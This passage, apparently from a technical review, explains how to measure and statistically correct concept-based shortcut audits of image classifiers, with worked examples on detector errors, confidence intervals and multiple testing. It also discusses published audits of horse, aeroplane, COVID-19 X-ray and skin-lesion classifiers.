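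Accuracy fell further when the background or scene had apparently misled the network, as when it answered "shower curtain" for a bathroom without one. It dropped from 75% to 54% in the first experiment and from 59% to 41% in the second, though the second drop was measured on only 18 pictures. An audit for shortcuts is meant to find such mistakes. The four wrong options were random ImageNet labels, so a worker could often guess the answer from the whole scene, and the maps may have drawn attention away from it. Shen and Huang also showed all five maps at once, so the effect of each method is unknown.

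Schrouff and colleagues tested whether concept scores for a whole class help people predict a network's labels. They asked 78 machine-learning researchers and practitioners to predict whether a network would label each of 40 pictures "zebra". Participants were right 69% of the time without an explanation, 65% with concept scores for the class, and 82% when they also had scores for the individual picture. The class-level scores alone did not help, but the researchers point out that the task was about single pictures, many of them unusual.

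The improvement to 82% is also less impressive than it looks, because participants could work out the answer from a picture's scores. For example, a cross between a donkey and a zebra scored zero for every concept, and the network had not called it a zebra. A participant could learn to read low scores as "not zebra" without understanding which concepts the network used. Accuracy rose from 66% to 84% on pictures that the network had labelled correctly, but only from 68% to 74% on its mistakes, and the smaller increase was not statistically significant.

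None of these studies gave people a table of percentages for named concepts. A suitable test would give people such a table, ask them to predict how often removing each concept from new pictures would change the classifier's answer, and compare their predictions with the measured rates.

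## How labelling errors and small samples distort the percentages

A flip rate of 24.5% is an estimate, because a detector or a person decided which images contain the watermark, and the count covers a limited number of images. Labelling and sampling errors don't depend on how faithful the explanation is, so they would remain even if every saliency map and edit were perfect.

### A detector that is right 95% of the time

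Suppose 5% of 40,000 pictures have a watermark. A detector finds 90% of them (its sensitivity) but also reports a watermark in 5% of the pictures without one (its false-positive rate). Editing out the watermark changes the classifier's answer in 24.5% of the real cases and 2% of the false ones, where the program repaints a harmless patch instead.

| | Pictures | Detections | Flips |
|---|---|---|---|
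| With a watermark | 2,000 | 1,800 | 441 |
| Without a watermark | 38,000 | 1,900 | 38 |
| All | 40,000 | 3,700 | 479 |

The analyst sees only the last row, where the presence rate is 9.25% instead of 5% and the flip rate is 12.9% instead of 24.5%. Only 48.6% of the detections are real. This example takes its figures from the horse and zebra experiment of Hinns and Martens. The table of flip rates in that experiment lists only values above 15%, so it would have omitted a watermark measured with this detector.

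The overall flip rate hardly changes. Editing every real watermark would flip 490 pictures, or 1.23%, and the analyst counts 479, or 1.20%. False detections add a few flips, which here nearly make up for those the detector missed. The overall flip rate is therefore safer to report when a detector produces many false alarms, though it is worse for spotting rare shortcuts.

A detector can report a presence rate close to the true one even when many of its detections are wrong. The 4.9% implied by the horse and zebra tables is close to the true 5%, but a detector that found only 60% of the watermarks and had a false-positive rate of 2% would also report 4.9%. About 39% of its detections would be false, and if those flipped 2% of the time, a measured flip rate of 24.5% would mean a true rate of about 39%. Hinns and Martens write that the model they used for watermarks, which accepts any word as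 a prompt, produces incorrect segments more often than models with a fixed list of labels, but they don't give its error rates.

### Correcting the presence rate

If the analyst knows the detector's error rates, simple algebra recovers the true presence rate. With true rate $\theta$, sensitivity $s$ and false-positive rate $f$, the detector reports

$$p = s\,\theta + f\,(1-\theta), \qquad\text{so}\qquad \theta = \frac{p-f}{s-f}$$

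This is the Rogan-Gladen formula, published in 1978 and used in medicine to estimate the true frequency of a disease from the results of an imperfect test. In the example, it gives $(0.0925-0.05)/(0.90-0.05)=0.05$, the correct frequency.

For a rare concept, the estimated presence rate depends much more on the false-positive rate than on the sensitivity. Assuming a false-positive rate of 4% gives an estimate of 6.1%, while assuming 6% gives 3.9%. The estimate changes less when the sensitivity is wrong by ten points, to 5.7% if it is assumed to be 80% and 4.5% if it is assumed to be 100%.

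The error rates are also uncertain, because they are estimated from a small human-labelled set. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) includes this uncertainty in its results in a study of reviews of scientific papers. An automatic judge decided whether pairs of items from different reviewers were similar. On the labelled pairs, it recognised 61 of 70 similar ones and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The analysis repeats the following procedure 10,000 times: it draws a new random sample of papers and new values for the two error rates, then applies the formula. The spread of the results gives the interval.

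An analyst can do the same by resampling images, and the resulting range may be wide. Three errors in 94 are compatible with a false-positive rate from about 1% to 9%. If a detector with that record found watermarks in 9.25% of images, the true presence rate could be from about 0.4% to 9.5%.

The formula also requires the error rates to be the same in the labelled set and in the images the analyst applies it to. This assumption can easily fail when the analyst compares two classes. Suppose the detector often mistakes stripes for lettering, so its false-positive rate is 10% for zebras but only 2% for horses, while its sensitivity is 90% for both. An analyst who pools the classes gets a false-positive rate of 6%.

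| | True presence rate | Detector reports | Corrected with pooled error rates | Corrected with the class's own error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horses | 8% | 9.0% | 3.6% | 8% |
| Zebras | 4% | 13.2% | 8.6% | 4% |

With the pooled correction, watermarks appear to be twice as common on zebras as on horses, when the opposite is true. Dividing both figures by 0.84 also widens the false gap from 4.2 to 5.0 percentage points.

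*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows this happening with real data. Two language models answered questions from MMLU-Pro, a set of exam-style questions, and other language models judged whether the answers were correct. Fiedler measures a judge's quality with Youden's $J$, which is sensitivity minus false-positive rate. A perfect judge has a $J$ of 1, and one that does no better than chance has a $J$ of 0. On the biology questions, one judge had a $J$ of 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for the other's. When a judge's error rates differ like this between models, correcting both models' scores with shared error rates can give a negative difference in accuracy, with high confidence, when the true difference is positive. This happened in one of the comparisons.

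Fiedler advises checking whether $J$ differs between the groups before using the same error rates for both, but this check isn't strict enough for rare concepts. In the table above, $J$ differs only slightly, at 0.88 for horses and 0.80 for zebras. If the detector found 98% of the watermarks on zebras, $J$ would be the same for both classes, and the comparison would still rank them in the wrong order. Comparing the false-positive rates directly is better, and this requires labelled images from each class.

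### When the detector and the classifier miss the same watermarks

The flip rate can be wrong even when the presence rate is correct. A faint watermark is hard for a detector to find, and it may also have little effect on the classifier. If half the watermarks are bold, with a flip rate of 45%, and half are faint, with a flip rate of 4%, the average flip rate is 24.5%. If the detector finds every bold one but only a fifth of the faint ones, the flip rate among its detections is 38%, even with no false alarms. The Rogan-Gladen formula would still recover the true presence rate of 5%, but multiplying that by 38% would give an overall flip rate of 1.9%, when the true value is 1.2%.

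The error shrinks quickly as the detector improves. When the detector finds four fifths of the faint watermarks, the flip rate among detections is 27%. So the analyst mainly needs to know what kind of watermark the detector misses, which a person can learn only by looking at pictures where it found nothing.

False detections are easier to correct. A person can check a random sample of the detections, discard the false ones and recompute the flip rate. In the example with 40,000 pictures, a random sample of 200 detections would contain about 97 real watermarks and 24 flips, while a random sample of 200 pictures would contain about 10 watermarks and two or three flips.

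### Combining many machine labels with a few human ones

A more general solution is prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, designed for cases where machine labels are plentiful and human labels are scarce. A person labels a random sample of $n$ images, and the machine labels these as well as $N$ others. The estimate is the machine's average minus its average error on the human-labelled images:

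$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(\tilde X_i) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big(f(X_j)-Y_j\big)$$

Here $f$ is the machine's label, 1 or 0, $\tilde X_i$ are the images without human labels, and $Y_j$ is the human label for image $X_j$. Suppose the detector finds watermarks in 9.25% of a large collection. In a random sample of 200 images, it finds 19, while a person finds 11. The detector's average error is 8 in 200, or 4 percentage points, and subtracting this from 9.25% gives an estimate of 5.25%.

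The 95% interval around it is

$$\hat\theta \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat\sigma^2_{f-Y}}{n}+\frac{\hat\sigma^2_f}{N}}$$

where $\hat\sigma^2_{f-Y}$ is the variance of the machine's errors and $\hat\sigma^2_f$ that of its labels. With a large $N$, the second term almost vanishes. The method needs no assumption about how the machine errs, so watermarks that look like stripes do no harm. But the human-labelled images must be a random sample of the images in the tally. For a comparison of horses with zebras, that again means labelling some of each.

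Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on photographs of galaxies to estimate the share with spiral arms. They needed 189 human labels to show that the share exceeds 20% when they also used machine labels, and 449 when they didn't. They needed 21 human labels instead of 35 to show from satellite images that part of the Amazon rainforest had disappeared. In both cases the machine labels alone gave a narrow interval that missed the true value, and a tally from an unchecked detector risks the same error.

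These examples are more favourable than a search for a rare shortcut. Adding the machine's labels to the human labels narrows the interval only when the machine's errors vary less than the human labels do. For a rare concept, this roughly means that the detector must mislabel fewer images than contain the concept. The watermark detector is almost 95% accurate, but it mislabels 5.25% of images and only 5% contain watermarks, so it doesn't narrow the interval.

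*PPI++*, a later version, avoids this problem by giving the machine labels a weight $\lambda$:

$$\hat\theta_\lambda = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} Y_j + \lambda\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(\tilde X_i) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} f(X_j)\right)$$

At $\lambda=0$ the estimate uses only the human labels, and at $\lambda=1$ it is the same as the original method's. *PPI++* (2023) reports that on the rainforest data, human labels alone beat the original method when few unlabelled images were available, and the new version beat both. On the galaxy data the two versions performed almost equally, because the machine's labels were very accurate.

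Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give variance formulas for all these methods. Applied to a concept in 5% of images, with 200 human labels and a very large number of machine labels, they give these margins of error in percentage points:

| Method | False-positive rate 5% | False-positive rate 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±3.0 | ±3.0 |
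| Rogan-Gladen | ±3.6 | ±1.8 |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±3.1 | ±1.7 |
| *PPI++* with the best weight | ±2.3 | ±1.6 |

With the poorer detector, the Rogan-Gladen correction is less precise than using the human labels alone. The best weight is about 0.48, which makes 200 human labels as precise as about 340 would be without the detector. Reducing false alarms to 1% helps far more than choosing between the last two methods. Chen and colleagues also prove that prediction-powered inference is more precise than Rogan-Gladen in large samples, and that for yes/no labels no method can beat the best-weighted version without further assumptions.

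In practice the analyst must estimate the best weight, usually from the same few human labels. *No Free Lunch* (2025) tested this on the galaxy images with small labelled sets. Intervals that used one sample for both the weight and the estimate contained the true value less often than ordinary intervals from human labels. Estimating the weight on one part of the labels and applying it to another part did better. The margins in the table are also likely to be too narrow, since 200 labels contain only about ten watermarks.

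The same approach can work for flips. For the overall flip rate, the human label is 1 if the image contains a watermark and removing it changes the class. Dividing this rate by the presence rate gives the flip rate among images that contain a watermark. In a study of proteins, Angelopoulos and colleagues compute a 97.5% interval for each of the two rates in a similar ratio, then combine the extremes to get a 95% interval for the ratio. For a watermark, the lower limit would be the lowest plausible overall flip rate divided by the highest plausible presence rate, and the upper limit would be the highest plausible overall flip rate divided by the lowest plausible presence rate. With two or three flips among 200 labels, the interval would be too wide to be useful.

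### Twelve images out of fifteen

Correct labels still leave the error from looking at only some images. The usual margin of error, $\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, works poorly for small counts. For 12 images out of 15 it runs from 60% to slightly over 100%, and for 0 out of 15 it has no width at all. The Wilson interval avoids both problems:

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z=1.96$$

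For GLARE's answer about sculptures in living rooms, the Wilson intervals are about 55% to 93% for walls (12 of 15 images) and 36% to 80% for sofas (9 of 15). The data don't establish that walls are more common than sofas. Even in the case most favorable to walls, only three images have a wall but no sofa and none has a sofa but no wall, and three tosses of a fair coin would all land the same way a quarter of the time. Lower in Vasu and Mangannavar's list, cushions (53%) and coffee tables (47%) differ by one image.

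Flip rates are less reliable because they use only the images that contain the concept. Among 300 images, a watermark with a presence rate of 5% and a flip rate of 24.5% appears about 15 times and produces three or four flips. With three flips, the interval runs from 7% to 45%. The analyst also has about a 12% chance of seeing at most one flip, and would then probably dismiss the watermark as harmless. A margin of 5 points would require about 280 images with a watermark, and therefore about 5,700 images in total.

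The table in which the watermark ranks first includes only segments that appear in at least 20 images. Hinns and Martens don't report how many images each segment appears in, but the 23.8% for "banner", in second place, could come from as few as 5 flips in 21 images, which would give an interval of about 11% to 45%. If the set had about 1,300 images per class, as is typical for ImageNet, the watermark's 24.5% would come from roughly 130 images and have a narrower interval of 18% to 33%. The order of the two is uncertain either way.

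Sorting by flip rate makes this worse, because the extreme values tend to come from the smallest samples. If thirty segments each have a true flip rate of 10% and each appear in 20 images, there is a 73% chance that at least one will have a measured rate of 25% or more. That segment would top the table, above the watermark, by luck. Printing the counts next to each percentage lets readers see which rates come from small samples, and sorting by the lower end of the interval largely prevents those segments from reaching the top by luck.

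These calculations treat each case as independent, but three trees in one photograph are not, since the classifier's decision on a fragile image may flip for all three. An analyst who counts segments should therefore resample whole images to get an interval, as the study of paper reviews did with whole papers.

### Seventy-eight concepts and three thousand pairs

An irrelevant concept has a 5% chance of passing a significance test when the threshold is 0.05. SECA, which tests each concept that crowd workers name, had 78 concepts for one set of pedestrian images. If none of them mattered, about 4 would still pass by chance. The 78 concepts form 3,003 pairs, and about 150 of those would pass.

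Balayn and colleagues test fewer combinations by pairing only concepts that were already significant. But a pair can then be significant because of just one of its members. Suppose the maps highlight a stripe on 60% of ambulances and 10% of vans, and sky in half of all images regardless of the vehicle. "Stripe AND sky" then appears for 30% of ambulances and 5% of vans. With 150 images of each, Cramér's V (the strength of association that SECA reports) is 0.33, well above the cut-off of 0.2, although the sky is irrelevant. "Sky" could easily have passed the first round by chance. To test the combination itself, the analyst should check whether sky still makes a difference among images with a stripe.

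Two standard methods correct for the number of tests. Holm's method limits the chance of even one false positive to 5%. It sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and compares the $k$-th with $0.05/(m-k+1)$, stopping at the first that exceeds its limit. The Benjamini-Hochberg method limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the reported concepts. It finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th p-value is at most $0.05\,k/m$ and reports the first $k$ concepts. An invented example with six concepts shows how the methods differ.

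| Concept | p-value | Holm limit | Benjamini-Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| watermark | 0.001 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 |
| grass | 0.009 | 0.0100 | 0.0167 |
| fence | 0.020 | 0.0125 | 0.0250 |
| sky | 0.030 | 0.0167 | 0.0333 |
| person | 0.045 | 0.0250 | 0.0417 |
| tree | 0.400 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |

Without a correction, five concepts are significant. Holm keeps the watermark and the grass, and Benjamini-Hochberg also keeps the fence and the sky. Benjamini-Hochberg suits a search for shortcuts better, because an analyst can test a few false leads by editing new images but will never follow up a shortcut missing from the table. Its guarantee on the false discovery rate holds for independent tests and for some kinds of related ones. A stricter version covers tests that may be related in any way, as they may be for columns that overlap heavily, such as "hair", "long hair" and "black hair".

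Balayn and colleagues describe neither correction, but their cut-off of 0.2 for V has much the same effect. With two classes and 300 images, a V of 0.2 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.0005. Holm's strictest limit for 78 concepts, 0.05/78, corresponds to a V of 0.197, and the strictest limit for the 3,003 pairs corresponds to a V of about 0.25. The cut-off is therefore reasonable for single concepts in a sample of that size and somewhat lenient for pairs. It would be too lenient with 100 images, where a V of 0.2 gives a p-value of about 0.05.

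They also expect annotators' errors not to affect the result, because SECA keeps only statistically significant concepts. This is true of random errors, which mostly weaken an association. But if annotators regularly mistake an ambulance's reflective tape for a stripe, the mistake occurs in only one class and will look highly significant.

Testing repeatedly as the images come in raises the chance of a false positive, just as testing many concepts does. An analyst who checks for significance at five evenly spaced points, and stops at the first success, has about a 14% chance of a false positive instead of 5%. Sequential tests allow repeated checks without this increase. One kind works like a series of bets. For each image, a program removes the watermark and, separately, repaints an unrelated patch of the same size. The analyst uses only the images where exactly one of the two edits flips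 the classifier's answer. If the watermark matters no more than the patch, each edit is equally likely to be the one that flips it. The analyst starts with 1 unit and always bets half the current sum on the watermark, so a win multiplies the sum by 1.5 and a loss halves it. In a fair game, the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 1 in 20, so the analyst can stop as soon as the sum reaches 20. That takes eight wins in a row, or a longer run with some losses. If the watermark's effect is strong, few edits are needed.

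### Other images and hidden groups

A narrow interval applies only to the kind of images that the analyst sampled. If $w_g$ is the share of images in setting $g$ and $r_g$ the flip rate there, the flip rate for the whole set is

$$r=\sum_g w_g\, r_g$$

and it changes whenever the shares do. The 6.4% flip rate for seals in new backgrounds, for example, gives all 15 backgrounds equal weight. With the rates that Aghakishiyeva and colleagues measured for each background, a biologist whose photographs are 40% beaches, 30% rocks and 30% winter scenes should expect 23%. The detector and the measurements are the same, and only the weights differ.

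The image set also limits which concepts can appear, since the concept names usually come with it. Vasu and Mangannavar used two image collections, ADE20K with 150 object names and Pascal VOC with 166, and describe the two vocabularies as completely disjoint. If so, tables built for the same classifier from each collection would have no rows in common, and an analyst could mistake this for a change in the classifier. Hinns and Martens recommend that developers include Counterfactual Frequency tables in model cards, the fact sheets that accompany a trained model. Developers would need to state which images and label list they used for each table.

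An average over one set of pictures can hide groups in which a concept has opposite effects. In this invented example, the classifier has learned to label watermarked pictures as horses if they were taken in fields and as zebras if they were taken in snow. All 200 pictures in the set show horses and have a watermark, which a program removes.

| Pictures | Number | Average change in the "horse" score | Flips from "horse" to "zebra" | Flips from "zebra" to "horse" |
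|---|---|---|---|---|
| In a field | 100 | −0.3 | 30 | 0 |
| In snow | 100 | +0.3 | 0 | 30 |
| All | 200 | 0 | 30 | 30 |

The average change in the score is zero, as if the watermark had no effect. The flip rate is 30% in both groups and overall. This correctly shows that the classifier relies on the watermark, but it doesn't show that removing the watermark corrects half of the flipped answers and makes the other half wrong. Hinns and Martens suggest splitting their tables by whether the original answer was wrong and whether the edit corrected it, which would separate the two groups here.

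However, the analyst has to think of the right split, and each split leaves fewer images per group. If 15 watermarked images are divided among four settings, each setting has about four images. If one of those four flips, the confidence interval for the flip rate is roughly 5% to 70%. Testing 78 concepts in four settings also requires 312 tests, and about 16 of them would be significant at the 0.05 level by chance.

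## Audits of medical classifiers and standard image collections

Researchers have also used explanations of many images to audit classifiers in which nobody had planted a shortcut. No one knows in advance what these classifiers rely on, so a claim such as "this network diagnoses from the lettering on the X-ray" needs evidence beyond the explanations that suggested it. That evidence can come from editing the images, comparing the classifier with another one, or testing it on images from another source.

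### Horses and the source tag

Lapuschkin and colleagues had already found the PASCAL VOC source tag by reading individual heatmaps. They then ran SpRAy on the horse pictures to see whether clustering would find it too. The method shrinks each heatmap to a grid of 20 by 20 cells and links it to the $k$ maps most similar to it. With $w_{ij}=1$ if maps $i$ and $j$ are linked and 0 otherwise, it computes

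$$L = D - W$$

where $W$ is the table of links and $D$ has the number of links of each map on its diagonal. The number of eigenvalues of $L$ that equal zero is the number of groups with no links between them. Real groups usually have a few links to one another, so the analyst looks for several eigenvalues near zero followed by a jump. (In practice the team used a rescaled version of $L$.) A person then looks at each group and decides what its maps have in common.

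For the Fisher vector classifier, the jumps came after the third and fourth eigenvalues. Lapuschkin and colleagues describe four groups: a horse with its rider, the tag in portrait pictures, the tag in landscape pictures, and hurdles or other signs of show jumping. When they clustered the photographs or their deep network's heatmaps instead, the largest jump came after the first eigenvalue, which indicates a single connected group. The four groups therefore reflect how this classifier responds, and searching the photographs alone would probably have missed them.

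SpRAy puts the tag in two groups because it compares maps cell by cell. Suppose each map has one hot cell with a value of 1. Two maps that are hot in the lower left corner have a distance of 0, even if one marks a tag and the other a stone. Two maps that mark the same tag in opposite corners have a distance of $\sqrt 2$, as do any two maps with different hot cells. Fitting portrait and landscape pictures to the same square grid probably shifts and stretches the tag differently, which is enough to separate it into two groups.

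Rare patterns are also hard to separate. Lapuschkin and colleagues link each map to $k$ others, where $k$ is the logarithm of the number of pictures, or about 6 for 400 pictures. A pattern in only five of them can't form a separate group, because each of the five maps can link to only four others with the same pattern and must link to at least two without it. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) used SpRAy to label which images contain a shortcut. They report that it struggles with complex features and when some groups are very small.

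They recommend clustering maps from a deeper layer of the network, where different concepts tend to activate different channels. This can separate concepts that overlap in the image, such as a colour cast and a background texture. But some differences don't fit a yes/no table. In one of Delzer and Bender's examples, every face has a watermark in the same corner, but the watermark is usually bolder on smiling faces. The classifier learned to use the boldness, but a "watermark" column would contain a 1 for every image.

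The evidence that the horse classifier relies on the tag is strong, though the cut-and-paste tests used only selected pictures. For a broader check, Lapuschkin and colleagues split the horse test pictures by whether they had a tag. The Fisher vector classifier detected considerably more of the horses in tagged pictures than in untagged ones, while the deep network was largely unaffected. The tagged pictures came from one horse-themed website and might be easier for other reasons, but then the deep network should also have done better on them. The usual benchmark score would not have revealed the problem, since the two classifiers had almost the same average precision for horses (80.45% and 81.60%).

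The same comparison gave a misleading result for hurdles. Both classifiers detected more horses in pictures with hurdles, but the deep network's heatmaps highlighted the horse and the rider's knees rather than the hurdle. Lapuschkin and colleagues conclude that this network responds to a horse photographed from the front in mid-jump. This conclusion is plausible but depends on the heatmaps being faithful. Erasing the hurdles would have been a more direct test.

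*Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) applied SpRAy to ImageNet and scored how cleanly the clusters separate, to find other possible shortcuts. In a test with coloured digits, the maps split into clear clusters for networks that had learned to use the planted colour. On ImageNet, a high score only indicates that a classifier treats some pictures of a class differently from others. For example, pictures of aeroplanes on the ground and in the air could form two clusters without any shortcut.

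### The padding around aeroplanes

Lapuschkin and colleagues tested the deep network's use of padding more thoroughly than the horse classifier's use of the tag. The network accepts only square pictures, so their software padded other pictures by copying their edge pixels outward. For an aeroplane in the sky, this usually produced smooth blue bands. SpRAy found a small cluster of aeroplane pictures whose heatmaps highlighted the top and bottom borders.

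They then changed the padding in all the test pictures of aeroplanes and measured the average change in the "aeroplane" score. Mirroring the picture, cropping it, and filling the padding with sky blue, a random colour or random noise all lowered the score. Noise lowered it most, but noise may disturb a network wherever it appears, and cropping may cut off part of the aeroplane. Comparing sky blue with random colours is more informative because both fill the same area with a uniform colour. Sky blue lowered the score considerably less than random colours.

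They repeated the test on pictures without aeroplanes. Padding with a suitable plain colour gave a higher "aeroplane" score than the other kinds of padding. The effect was larger for the roughly 3,800 landscape pictures, which need padding at the top and bottom, than for the roughly 900 portrait pictures, which need it at the sides. This agrees with the heatmaps, which were hottest at the top and bottom.

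A class average would have hidden this shortcut. Lapuschkin and colleagues compared the relevance outside each object's box with the relevance inside it, and found that the deep network depended only weakly on context for aeroplanes on average. They conclude that padding influences the network but isn't its main evidence. They also warn that the network could produce many false alarms with a camera pointed at the sky, but they didn't test this because they used only PASCAL VOC pictures.

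### COVID-19 in chest X-rays

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, could test their networks on images from other hospitals. They trained these networks in the same way as the published COVID-19 detectors, on similar data, rather than auditing the published detectors. They built two datasets.

| | X-rays without COVID-19 | X-rays with COVID-19 |
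|---|---|---|
| Dataset I | 112,120 from one US hospital | 408 from scientific publications and websites |
| Dataset II | 96,270 from one hospital in Valencia, Spain | 1,596 from hospitals in the same region |

In both datasets, the X-rays of patients with COVID-19 came from different collections than the X-rays of patients without it. A network could therefore classify every X-ray correctly by recognising its collection, without learning anything about the disease.

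The networks trained on Dataset I did well on new X-rays from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on Dataset II. The team selected its networks by AUC, on which guessing scores 0.5, so "half" presumably refers to the part above 0.5; a fall from 0.98 to 0.74 would be an example. Networks trained on Dataset II also did well on X-rays like their own and poorly on those from Dataset I, so collecting all the images in one region had not solved the problem.

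DeGrave, Janizek and Lee also tested other explanations for the loss. Simpler classifiers had the same problem, so network size wasn't the cause. They then tested whether the loss came from the two datasets defining the disease differently. X-rays in publications probably tend to show visible signs of COVID-19, while the Spanish diagnoses came from laboratory tests, and a patient can test positive with clear lungs. But the loss remained when they counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of the disease.

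The researchers looked at saliency maps to find out what the networks were using. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also frequently highlighted arrows, the edges of the picture, and laterality markers, the letters that show which side of the body is which. "Frequently" here is a general description, not a salience rate. The researchers also trained image generators to make X-rays from one group look like those from the other. The generators made the lungs more or less opaque, as a radiologist would expect, but they also often added or removed markers.

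The researchers then swapped the laterality markers between X-rays with and without COVID-19. A marker typical of the COVID-19 X-rays raised the predicted odds of the disease, and a marker typical of the others lowered them. Swapping random patches of the same size, as a control, changed the output significantly less. Moving the collarbone region to the top edge of the X-ray also raised the predicted odds. Patients' positions differed between the two collections, so the networks had apparently learned to use position as a clue.

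Together, the loss on outside data and the marker swaps make a strong case that the networks rely on shortcuts and that this matters in practice. The loss alone doesn't show which shortcuts caused it, and the swaps don't measure how much of it is due to markers.

A classifier can do well on outside data by using a shortcut that also works there. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in both datasets, and that the difference in positioning was also present in both. They conclude that only a minority of the networks' performance comes from signs of the disease. This goes beyond their measurements, because they showed that the networks lose half of their performance on outside data, but not how much of the remaining half comes from sex or positioning.

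*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) looks for shortcuts in the images before anyone audits a classifier. It tests whether networks that each detect one shortcut, such as a difference in sharpness, can separate X-rays with and without COVID-19. The sharpness and contrast networks could do so in COVIDx, an open collection that computer scientists assembled, but not in three collections that medical professionals curated.

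The result shows which shortcuts are available to a classifier, but not which ones it uses. BIMCV, one of the three collections without these shortcuts, also supplied the COVID-19 X-rays for Dataset II. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee paired them with negatives from another collection, which can introduce differences that BIMCV doesn't have on its own. Sharpness and contrast would also be missing from most concept tables, because they are properties of the whole image and no segment is labeled with them.

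### Pen marks on skin

*Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images* cites an earlier test of how skin markings affect a network that separates moles from melanomas. The network classified several benign moles as more dangerous when they had marks beside them, and its specificity, the share of benign moles it classifies as benign, fell significantly. This measure is closer to a flip rate than Pfau and colleagues' measure of ink saliency is, because it counts changed diagnoses.

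Marked moles can differ from unmarked ones in other ways, since doctors choose which to mark. The most convincing comparison therefore uses photographs of the same mole before and after marking. Selection can also affect networks given only images of cancers. The melanoma study included pictures with surgical marks on the grounds that the marks mattered less when every lesion needed removal. According to the same study, however, thick, suspicious-looking melanomas might be outlined more often. A network could then use the outline to estimate how advanced a melanoma is.

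### Five skin classifiers and two dermatologists

The audit closest to a concept tally is *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* (DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, 2023), published in a journal as *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI* (2023). It examines five classifiers that separate melanomas from harmless lookalikes: two from academic research, two from smartphone apps, and a smaller version of the winning entry in a competition. People could already use the apps, although Stanford HAI, a university institute, noted at the time that the US Food and Drug Administration had not approved any image-based computer vision model for dermatology.

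Saliency maps are a poor fit for this task because the features doctors look for, such as dark pigment and multiple colours, often occupy the same pixels. For each classifier, the researchers instead trained a separate image generator on each of two photograph collections. From one photograph, the generator made a version that the classifier called benign and a version that it called malignant. If the malignant version had a darker lesion and pinker skin, the classifier might be using those differences to decide.

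An earlier version of the generator could also change features that didn't affect the classifier's answer. It was trained to make each picture resemble real pictures that get the same answer, and those may share irrelevant features. DeGrave, Cai and colleagues required only that each picture look like a real photograph. This removes one reason for irrelevant changes, but some visible differences may still not affect the answer.

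The two dermatologists rejected pictures with obvious artefacts, and a photograph stayed in the study only if its pairs passed the checks for all five classifiers. This left 92 ordinary photographs from a set of 889, plus 100 taken through a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument for skin. The five classifiers together had 960 pairs. At the reported pace of 20 pairs in half an hour, each dermatologist needed about 24 hours. The selection made the classifiers easier to compare, but the results may not apply to photographs whose edits failed.

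Each dermatologist saw the pairs in random order, without knowing which classifier they came from or which version was "malignant". They described the differences in their own words for the first 100 pairs, then grouped these descriptions into a list to choose from, and could still add new terms. The score for a classifier $c$, an attribute $a$ and a direction $d$ (more of the attribute in the benign version, or more in the malignant one) is the average over images $i$ and evaluators $e$:

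$$\bar s_{c,a,d}=\frac{1}{|I|\,|E|}\sum_{i\in I}\sum_{e\in E}s_{e,c,a,d,i}$$

where $s$ is 1 if that person recorded that difference in that pair and 0 otherwise.

With two evaluators, a difference that only one of them notices counts as half. A score of 40% could therefore mean that both noticed it in the same 40% of pairs, or that one noticed it in 80% and the other never did. The researchers also report Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, but they use it to compare each dermatologist's judgment of which version looked more malignant with the classifier's. Kappa was negative for one classifier, ModelDerm, on dermatoscope pictures, a type absent from its training data. ModelDerm treated darker lesions in these pictures as less dangerous, contrary to medical practice.

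Darker pigment in the lesion was the most common difference for every classifier, and the dermatologists recorded it in most pairs. The classifiers also responded to features that doctors don't normally use, including hair, skin texture and the colour of the surrounding skin. In the dermatoscope pictures, the dermatologists recorded a pinker background in up to 42% of pairs, depending on the classifier. The two versions in every pair got opposite answers, so this is a share of successful edits. Several attributes can change in the same pair, so the 42% doesn't measure how often a pinker background alone would change the answer.

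To test the pink tint on its own, the researchers shifted the colour of all 20,260 dermatoscope pictures in the collection and reran the classifiers. The directions of the effects matched the dermatologists' records. For example, DeepDerm scored pinker pictures as more benign, while the app Scanoma scored them as more malignant. But the sizes of the effects did not follow the dermatologists' counts. The 42% count was for the competition-style classifier, while the colour shift had its largest effect on DeepDerm, whose score fell by 0.17. DeGrave, Cai and colleagues caution that the two measures aren't directly comparable, because the frequency also depends on what the generator tends to change and what people notice.

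They could not test most of the other attributes this way, because no reliable method could add an irregular pigment pattern, for example, without changing anything else. When they retrained the generators, the same attributes differed between the versions, so random variation in training is unlikely to explain the results. A bias shared by all the generators could still explain them.

The darker background skin in many malignant versions is more worrying, but its cause is unclear. The classifiers may treat darker skin as a sign of cancer, or they may respond to shadows and camera settings, and the generated pictures can't show which. All five classifiers also performed poorly on 282 photographs from Stanford clinics, which none of them had trained on. These photographs include diverse skin tones but also rare conditions, so the poor results don't confirm that skin colour was the cause.

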